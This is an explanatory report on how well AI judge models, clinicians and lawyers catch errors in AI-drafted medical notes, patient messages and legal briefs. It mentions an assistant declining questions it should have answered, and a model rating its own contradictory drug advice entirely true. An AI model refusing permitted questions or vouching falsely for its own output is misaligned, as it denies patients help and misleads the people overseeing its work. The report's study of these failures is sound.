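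The judge therefore caught 90.2% of the incorrect responses and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the correct ones. The published "sensitivity" of 94.6% is the share of correct responses it passed, not the share of errors it caught. Of the responses it passed, 3.8% were wrong, compared with 27.8% of all responses before the check. In seven of the 35 cases the judge missed, the assistant had declined a question it should have answered, and the judge accepted the refusal as correct. The study does not report how dangerous the missed errors were.

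Half of the judge model's 50 false alarms were on answers that were relevant but vague, for example about timing or technique. The judge held these answers to a stricter standard than the physicians did. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that were wrong, was 87%, but it would fall to about 34% if only 3% of all responses were wrong.

Several conditions helped produce this result. The judge saw the passages that the assistant had retrieved and could consult a separate collection of approved clinical guidance. It followed a fixed sequence of questions instead of giving a general opinion, and its instructions contained examples. The researchers had refined those instructions on 132 questions written by physicians, then left them unchanged for the real patients. All the patients came from one health system, and some asked several questions, so the published intervals are probably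 too narrow. The assistant and the judge were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and shared some of their evidence, so an error in an approved leaflet could have misled both.

### Six judges on German clinical texts

Pakull and colleagues tested all three formats and found much less reason to trust a model as judge. They used texts from routine documentation at a German university hospital, which clinicians had assessed in earlier studies. Six models acted as judges: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral Small and Google's MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training. Each judged every item three times under several sets of instructions. The researchers also combined the verdicts of three of the models by majority vote.

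To measure the practical effect, they chose one well-performing judge per format and counted how many decisions would change if that judge replaced the experts.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 105 summaries of medical reports, 97 of nursing notes | 57.2% of score categories changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Choosing | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one of each pair written by a person | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
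| Flagging | 710 sections of letters explaining results to cancer patients | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5% to 18% |

The scoring figure is not as bad as it sounds, because it counts a change from 4 to 5 as much as a change from 1 to 5, and individual experts also departed from the panel's verdict. On the nursing summaries, most judges' average error was not statistically different from the human benchmark of 0.82 points. The direction of the changes is more worrying. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored reports an average of 0.66 points too high for accuracy and 1.31 too high for succinctness, but too low for thoroughness. A team that relied on it would tend to accept long summaries with mistakes.

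The choice of model mattered most for flagging. Recall of harmful errors ranged from 0.13 for MedGemma to 0.90 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both with detailed rules in their instructions. The 10.2% miss rate comes from this best result, and the researchers selected the judge on the same texts, so it would probably miss more errors on new ones.

The judge with the highest recall also had the lowest agreement with the experts, a Gwet's AC1 of 0.517 compared with a median of about 0.84. Pakull and colleagues attribute the low agreement to false alarms. If the coefficient covers the same sections as the recall, the judge must have flagged about a third of the error-free sections, whether 5% or 20% of all sections contained errors. A hospital that chose its judge by agreement with experts would have rejected the one that caught the most errors. A version of the same model that reasons before answering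 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the errors.

The researchers used open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest closed models would do. It is also unclear how much of the weakness is due to German. Earlier work found that judges are less consistent outside English, but nobody gave these models the same texts in both languages. The contrast with English studies comes partly from how agreement was measured. When Pakull and colleagues calculated agreement across all scoring criteria, as English studies often do, it also looked respectable, with coefficients of 0.62 to 0.87. Each format was tested on different texts, so the poor results for choosing may reflect the difficulty of discharge summaries rather than the format.

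### Position and style

A judge that compares two texts can show position bias, meaning its choice changes when the texts are swapped. In the German audit, swapping the order reversed 17% to 34% of choices, depending on the judge. MedGemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons and leaves some pairs undecided.

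The judges also favoured machine-written text more than the experts did. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The selected judge also preferred the human-written summary in most comparisons, but it chose the model's in 33.7% and never declared a tie.

Models may recognise or prefer their own writing, but that does not explain most of the effect here, because Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote the summaries and other judges leaned towards them more strongly than it did. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the judges reward stylistic features that language models share. Croxford and colleagues also found no sign that judges favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4o often judged its own more strictly than Mixtral 8x22B judged them. Genovese and colleagues describe an older experiment that fits the shared-style explanation,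 in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even where people preferred the human version.

If a hospital uses a language model to judge only AI drafts, a bias toward AI style raises all the scores and makes any fixed pass mark too lenient. The bias could do more harm after a physician has corrected a draft, because the corrected version may score lower than the original.

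A judge may give different verdicts on the same text, even when assessing it on its own. When the German researchers repeated the flagging task with a different random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices), the verdicts on a section disagreed between 6.5% and 10.3% of the time.

### Errors that models share

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a model drafting the invented brief assumes that every civil appeal is due in 30 days. A second model that has learned the same rule without the exception for federal agencies will approve the deadline, and readers may mistake the models' agreement for independent confirmation.

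*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, with answers from 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

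Models from the same company had more similar errors, but only by 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and other recorded features. Accuracy mattered more than company on the first set, where the most accurate models had the most similar errors. Models from different companies can also make almost the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

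The researchers then used models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge scored less accurate models too highly, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it matched its own. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because they counted right answers as wrong when these differed from their own.

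*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and some of this agreement came from flaws in the test. Such flaws probably make strong models look more alike than they are, since faulty questions make up a larger share of the few they get "wrong". Strong models also have fewer errors to share. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions cannot both be wrong on more than 10%, however alike they are.

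Newer models still fail together more often than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had each of 38 models answer ten sets of questions five times. They scored how often two models failed together on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance, after adjusting for how tempting each wrong answer is, and 1 means the models always fail together. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

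Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they share many patterns. They also corrected for differences in which characters the texts contain. The measure predicted shared failures on all ten sets of questions, though weakly. Similarity in meaning, a more common measure, hardly predicted them. An organisation could use the compression method to look for a reviewer unlike its drafting model, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether a pair chosen this way catches more errors.

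Current legal results are even less encouraging. In Manrique and colleagues' test on Colombian law, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting can cancel out scattered errors, but it can't correct errors that most of the models share. A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

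All these tests had models answer questions, mostly from memory. A reviewer that reads the relevant rule or patient record may notice the first model's errors, so these rates probably overstate how often it would repeat them. None of the studies measured how large the overstatement is.

### Models that check their own answers

The drafting model is the easiest reviewer to use, and some lawyers have relied on repeated AI review of their briefs. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had GPT-4o check its own answer in September 2024. The prompt was written as if by a 23-year-old patient who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The answer gave conflicting instructions, to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and to stop it immediately.

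GPT-4o took 42 seconds to split the answer into 13 claims and rate them all true. When asked separately to look for contradictions, it did not find this one. Three pharmacists took an average of 18 minutes to check the answer and found nothing false, but they wanted the drug stopped immediately and thought the answer understated the importance of folic acid. Switching the reviewer to a second model, OpenBioLLM-70B, did not help, because it also rated every claim true.

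GPT-4o did much better on 20 separate medical statements, half of them false, and its ratings matched the pharmacists' on every one. Someone else had written those statements, and each could be judged alone, whereas noticing the contradiction about isotretinoin required comparing two parts of the text. The study did not test which of these differences mattered, and because it used one patient scenario and an old model, it cannot show how common such failures are today. But even if a model rates every sentence true, the advice as a whole may not be safe.

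### What improves a judge

The evidence best supports giving the reviewer access to the source. VeriFact's verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts more often when its judge received more of the patient's record, and GPT-5 caught more citation errors when it had access to databases. The judges in the Croxford and Mayo Clinic studies also had the source, but neither study tested them without it.

The evidence for asking narrow questions is more indirect. Collaco and colleagues credit part of their result to the fixed sequence of questions, but did not compare it with asking for a general opinion. The German judges scored whether a summary was comprehensible about as well as experts did, but varied enormously in judging whether it was thorough. This suggests replacing "Is this summary accurate?" with questions such as "Does the creatinine value match the latest laboratory report?" However, the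 judge will then check only for errors that somebody thought to ask about.

Giving judge models more detailed instructions had opposite effects in two studies. Pakull and colleagues gave their judges the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and all six models' scores moved further from the experts'. Genovese and colleagues found the opposite for a GPT-4o judge of medical answers, whose average error on a scale of 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.94 with examples and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. They measured error against a single reviewer's scores on 94 items, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

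Choosing a reviewer from a different company has shown only small benefits. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, the rate of shared errors differed by a few percentage points between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies. The Mayo Clinic judge caught 90% of errors although it was the same model as the assistant. An organisation should not accept a weaker reviewer just because another company made it.

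Panels of judges have produced mixed results. In an older experiment reviewed by Genovese and colleagues, a panel of small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on simple factual questions (a kappa of 0.906 compared with 0.841 on one set). Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from a majority vote. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary, the correlation with physicians fell to 0.768. In one case, physicians gave a summary 3 for organisation. A single judge also gave it 3, because one event was out of order, but two judges agreed on 5 after discussing it.

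Including expert-labelled cases as examples in the instructions made all six German judge models better at choosing between texts, by up to 14 percentage points. When the task was flagging, the examples raised one model's recall by 17 points but lowered another's by 15. An organisation therefore has to test examples on its own task before relying on them.

The second use is to measure how often the judge is wrong, which Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend for every pairing of judge and drafting model. Once its recall r and false positive rate f are known, a team can estimate the true share of wrong texts from the share that the judge flags:

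share wrong = (share flagged − f) ÷ (r − f).

For example, if the Mayo Clinic judge flagged 20% of next month's responses, about 17% of all the responses would be wrong, provided the kinds of question and error stayed the same. The formula corrects the overall error rate but cannot identify the errors the judge missed.

The estimate can be no more reliable than the labelled sample. If experts have labelled 20 errors and the judge catches 18, its recall could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 200 errors and 180 caught, the range narrows to 85–94%. The team would also need to repeat the measurement periodically, because a judge's error rates can change, as those of Claude Opus 4.7 did.

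## Review by clinicians

Hospitals generally treat AI-written notes and messages as drafts, so a clinician has to approve the text and has a chance to catch errors that the automated checks miss. How much the clinician can check from memory depends on the document. A physician who has just seen a patient remembers the conversation and may immediately notice a wrong symptom in the AI scribe's note. A physician answering a patient's message may not have seen the patient for months, and has to open the chart to learn which drugs the patient takes. To find the errors in the invented discharge summary, the reviewer would need the laboratory results, the cardiologist's note and the radiologist's report, but would find nothing in the summary that gives a reason to open any of them.

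Reviewers also work fast. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians took a median of 32 seconds to turn a draft into a finished discharge note. The clinicians who built the reference standard for VeriFact needed about two and a half minutes per statement, so at their pace a summary with 30 claims would take 75 minutes. A physician who signs within a minute must be comparing most of the text with memory and looking up only what seems odd. Skipping lookups is part of the appeal of these tools. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026), based on interviews with 15 primary care physicians, a Dutch family doctor said her tool saved time because she no longer had to search PubMed.

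### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily, and researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system did not prompt them to.

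A physician who has read the cardiologist's note but still signs a summary that falsely says "Cardiology advised stopping apixaban" makes an error of commission. Forgetting the follow-up scan for a spot on the patient's lung because the summary doesn't mention it is an error of omission. The physician may doubt the false sentence when reading it, but nothing in the summary shows that the scan is missing. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

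The bias seems to be stronger when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

A physician who misses an error in AI output may be showing automation bias, but may also not have known the right answer, or might have made the same mistake writing the text unaided. To tell these explanations apart, a study must compare physicians who saw the faulty output with physicians who did not.

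### A simulated inbox

The best-known test of clinicians reviewing AI drafts is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained a serious error:

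- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. If physicians caught errors at the same rate in practice, their review would cut the share of seriously wrong replies by only about a third, for example from 3% to 2%.

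Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply but left the error in place. A hospital that counts edits to check whether physicians read the drafts would have recorded those edited replies as carefully reviewed.

The simulation included only one or two examples of each kind of error, so it cannot show whether missing warnings are harder to catch than false statements. Fifteen physicians missed the omitted ketoacidosis warning, but at least 13 also missed the misspelt drug name and the outdated vaccine advice.

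In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These answers covered all 18 drafts, 14 of which had no serious error, so they show trust in the tool more than confidence in having caught its mistakes. But a physician who believes the drafts are safe has little reason to read the next one closely.

Biro and colleagues measured how many errors got through, but they had no group of physicians who wrote replies without AI. Their results therefore cannot show how many of those errors the physicians would have made on their own.

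### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Randomised trials can provide better evidence on that question, although they mostly test diagnosis rather than checking a draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

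Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, and the faulty advice contained errors in only three, so the harm in those three was probably greater. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss would be larger among physicians who read the advice.

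Every participant had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and they had 75 minutes for the six cases, more than 12 minutes per case, so ignorance of AI and extreme haste don't explain this result. However, the comparison group received correct AI advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a measure of accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

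Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

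| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy while its AI worked well could not tell which readers depended on it. The suggestions were ratings on a scale and did not come from a language model. A rating gives the reader less to examine than a written explanation does.

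*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of this kind use short written cases. A physician with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, which may expose bad advice. But the physician also faces interruptions and has other patients waiting, so it is hard to say whether review would be better or worse in practice than in the trials.

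### Rare errors

Errors were common in all these experiments, affecting half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and 22% of the messages in the simulated inbox. In ordinary use, however, most drafts are sound, and a physician may read dozens before encountering a serious error.

Biro and colleagues suspected that even a 22% error rate was low enough to make the physicians less vigilant because, they wrote, complacency grows as automation becomes more reliable. This is a reasonable guess, but their simulation could not test it because every physician saw the same mix of drafts. A test would show two groups of physicians the same errors but give one group many more correct drafts.

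The formula for precision holds recall fixed as errors become rarer. That is a fair assumption for a program, but it may be false for a person, whose attention may lapse when there are fewer errors to find. Suppose that 4% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch two thirds of them, so 1.3% of the messages patients receive are wrong. A better model then cuts the error rate in drafts to 1%, but reviewers become less attentive because it is more reliable, and they catch only one third. The share of wrong messages reaching patients falls by half, to 0.7%, but it would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level if reviewers had stayed as attentive.

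If reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, they miss even more errors in practice than the experiments suggest. Song and colleagues' study provides limited evidence against this effect, because only one of its 50 drafts contained invented content and most of the physicians removed it.

### When review works

Song and colleagues tested a small model that drafts discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul. The model is Llama 3 8B from Meta, further trained on medical text and the hospital's own notes. Six emergency physicians each completed notes for 50 past cases. The model's only fabrication was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in.

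These physicians had an unusual advantage because each had written notes by hand for all 50 cases, then taken an hour's break before editing the model's drafts for the same cases. They had already reviewed each patient's record and decided what mattered, so they probably remembered that the patient had no splint. Their familiarity with the cases may also explain part of the time saved. The sample was small, and five out of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

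In the same study, editing did not make the notes measurably more correct overall. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for completeness (4.23 compared with 4.34) and correctness (4.38 compared with 4.45), but higher for conciseness. The raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the differences in completeness and correctness disappeared when the analysis used only each rater's first 50 cases, so editing probably did little harm. Six of the drafts also left something out. The physicians' own handwritten notes omitted the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that most of these gaps were unimportant. Song and colleagues do not report whether the physicians filled them in when editing.

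Human review looks much more effective in older research on notes dictated to speech recognition software. In the research, which O'Kane and colleagues cite, review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Physicians may not have caught all of these errors themselves, since hospitals that use dictation often have professional transcriptionists correct the text before the physician signs it. Dictated notes are also easier to check than a language model's drafts, because the person who dictated a note knows what it should say, and a misheard word often makes the sentence read strangely. A language model's errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the draft.

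In both successes, the reviewer seems to have already known what the text should say. The physicians in the simulated inbox had to work that out while reading someone else's answer. They could have noticed the ketoacidosis only by thinking through the child's symptoms themselves, and the reply about stomach viruses had already given them a conclusion. No study has varied this factor while keeping the errors the same, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It suggests that a physician who looked after the patient all week should review the discharge summary, rather than a colleague covering for the day.

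### What clinicians change in practice

Clinicians correct more than punctuation in AI-drafted notes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI scribes' drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. They found 713 edited passages and sorted them by content, allowing a passage to belong to several categories.

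| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Medical or everyday wording, and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone and degree of certainty | 7.2% |

One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID", a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug, to a usable one, "Keppra 500 mg BID" (BID means twice a day). Others replaced "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy", or "due to" with "likely due to". Some edits added facts missing from the draft, such as that a patient lives with a spouse, so clinicians do repair some omissions.

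These figures cannot show how well the clinicians reviewed their notes, because Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that someone had edited. They didn't count the notes that entered the record unedited, or the errors that remained in the edited ones. Many of the edits also added detail to statements that were not wrong.

Physicians using AI drafts for real patient messages appear more sceptical than those in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. Ignoring a poor draft and writing a new reply is also an effective form of review. Clinicians become less likely to do this as drafts improve, or if managers expect them to use the drafts.

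*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program trained to tell the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted ones did hardly better than chance, and the two groups did not differ measurably in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Physicians who examine the patient themselves may therefore be less easily influenced by a chatbot than physicians reading written cases. However, comparing whole groups of notes could miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a dangerous suggestion.

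### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a ready-made answer stops reviewers from thinking for themselves, they could write down their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. One group saw the model's analysis first, while the other entered its own diagnoses before seeing the model's.

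Physicians who made their own assessment before seeing the AI's output scored 82%, those who saw the output first scored 85%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect the patient most, physicians who saw the output first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

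This result is weaker evidence against deciding first than it looks. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's advice, and the model alone scored at least as high as the physicians did with its help. When advice is usually right, deferring to it raises the average score. Deciding first is meant to help when the advice is wrong, and the trial did not set out to measure that effect.

The design was also flawed because physicians who went first typed their diagnoses into the system, which seems to have influenced the model's answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The physicians may have taken this overlap as confirmation. A hospital could avoid this problem by running the model before the physician's diagnoses are entered and keeping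 the model's answer hidden until the physician has finished.

For a discharge summary, deciding before seeing the AI's draft would mean writing the summary, which is the work the AI was meant to save. It would be quicker for the physician to list the few things the summary must contain, such as medication changes and planned scans, before opening the draft, and then check the draft against that list for omissions. These trials did not test this approach.

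### Warning signals

Software could also direct the reviewer's attention to doubtful statements. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial of a related idea. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of them. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

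The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the reminder or the traffic light was responsible, because the same physicians saw both.

The benefit may be smaller for errors that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models that rated the advice had no special tendency to make the same mistakes. Models often share their natural errors, so the light may turn green for a wrong recommendation. A physician who has learned to trust the light would check that recommendation less closely than if there were no light.

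The signal also applied to a recommendation as a whole. To highlight single claims in a discharge summary, a hospital would need a checker such as VeriFact, which performs worst on unsupported statements.

### Links and explanations

Linking each claim to its source makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians, most of them fully trained dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease on their own, then saw answers from CORA. This retrieval system, which ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in the test, cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers and could then change their own.

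Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. The harmful changes depended strongly on the citations.

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
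| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The citations may not have caused this, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read the citation more generously. The groups are also small.

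Trusting a supportive citation was still a sensible policy on average. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The policy fails in the remaining 7% of supported answers, where the source appears to support a wrong answer. CORA's advantage over physicians working alone was also limited to questions with one right answer, which much clinical advice doesn't have.

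Links to the patient's own record may be safer than links to medical literature. A clinician can open the laboratory report to check whether the creatinine was 1.3 or 1.8, but has to interpret how a guideline passage applies to the patient. However, a link to a note that repeats someone's mistake would make a false sentence look well supported, and links can't help with information the summary leaves out.

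Studies differ on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of how the AI had reached them did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study with radiology cases, found that an account of the model's reasoning helped physicians notice and correct its mistakes. An explanation probably helps when it contains a step that the physician can check and find wrong, but if it is merely fluent, it gives the physician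 another reason to agree.

### Planting known errors

A hospital could test how well its clinicians review drafts by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did. It would insert a known error in a small share of drafts, record whether the reviewer corrects it, and block any uncorrected draft from reaching the patient or the record. This would give an estimate of recall, which a hospital cannot get from ordinary work.

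Estimating one physician's detection rate requires many planted errors. A physician who catches two out of four could have a true detection rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. With 20 out of 40, the range is 34% to 66%. Few hospitals would want to plant 40 errors in each physician's drafts, so the method is better suited to measuring a department or comparing two designs of the review screen. The result also depends on which errors are planted, because how often reviewers catch misspelt drug names is weak evidence of whether they would notice a missing scan.

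Planting errors might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it, because reviewers would see errors more often and could learn afterwards which ones they had missed. The trials described here used planted errors only for measurement, so it is unknown whether they make reviewers better. Planting errors also takes clinicians' time, and if the software that blocks drafts with planted errors fails, an invented error could reach a patient.

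### What regulators expect of the reviewer

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on this condition in its guidance on such software. The condition is a sensible requirement for the software, since nobody can check a recommendation whose basis is hidden, but it does not ensure that the review happens or succeeds. The physicians in the dermatology study could see the basis for each answer on the screen and had to judge it before they could continue, and they still abandoned correct answers.

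Once it takes effect for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Knowing that AI can be wrong is unlikely to be enough for clinicians to catch its errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been taught to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In the trial of warning signals, whose participants also had AI training, physicians did measurably better when the information on their screen was changed. A developer could therefore run the same kind of test to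 show that human oversight of its product works, planting errors in the output, showing it to clinicians on the product's real screen, and reporting how many errors they caught.

Both sets of rules are written mainly for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. They may not cover a program that only drafts notes or routine replies, even though a draft about stomach viruses can delay a child's treatment just as a wrong diagnosis can.

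## Review by lawyers, opponents and judges

Several people may check a legal brief before a court relies on it. One lawyer drafts it, sometimes with AI, and another may supervise the work and sign it. The opposing lawyers read it to answer it. A law clerk, a lawyer who works for the judge, usually studies it next, then the judge. The lawyer who signs has the clearest duty to check the citations, but the opposing lawyers often have the strongest motive to do so.

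### The duty to read the cited cases

In American federal trial courts, a lawyer's duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that lawyers must at a minimum read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that these exist and are valid. A lawyer therefore does not satisfy the duty by finding the case in a lookup or by having a second model approve the citation.

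*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, applies the same principle in a state court. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of which were fabricated. The court held that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 is more flexible. As quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it makes the level of verification depend on the tool and the task, and requires managing lawyers to set clear AI policies. It also allows less review of well-tested tools. A lawyer could reasonably use this allowance when checking an internal summary of documents, but it seems to be of little use for a case cited in court, because *Park* requires the lawyer to read the case however reliable the tool is.

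A lawyer who tried to read every case cited in the invented brief would discover the fabricated case, the misquotation and the misrepresentation, but would need a citator to learn that another case had been overruled.

Courts do not punish every breach of this duty. When a federal court in the Second Circuit raises the matter itself, it must find subjective bad faith before imposing sanctions under Rule 11. A lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out whether a citation is real acts in bad faith, but an honest oversight is not bad faith.

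### Drafters and signing lawyers

The best-documented failure occurred in a trademark case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Judge Failla devoted 33 pages of the February 2026 opinion to one lawyer's citations. His motion to dismiss cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He testified that he had run arguments from the brief through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran it through AI" again. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself.

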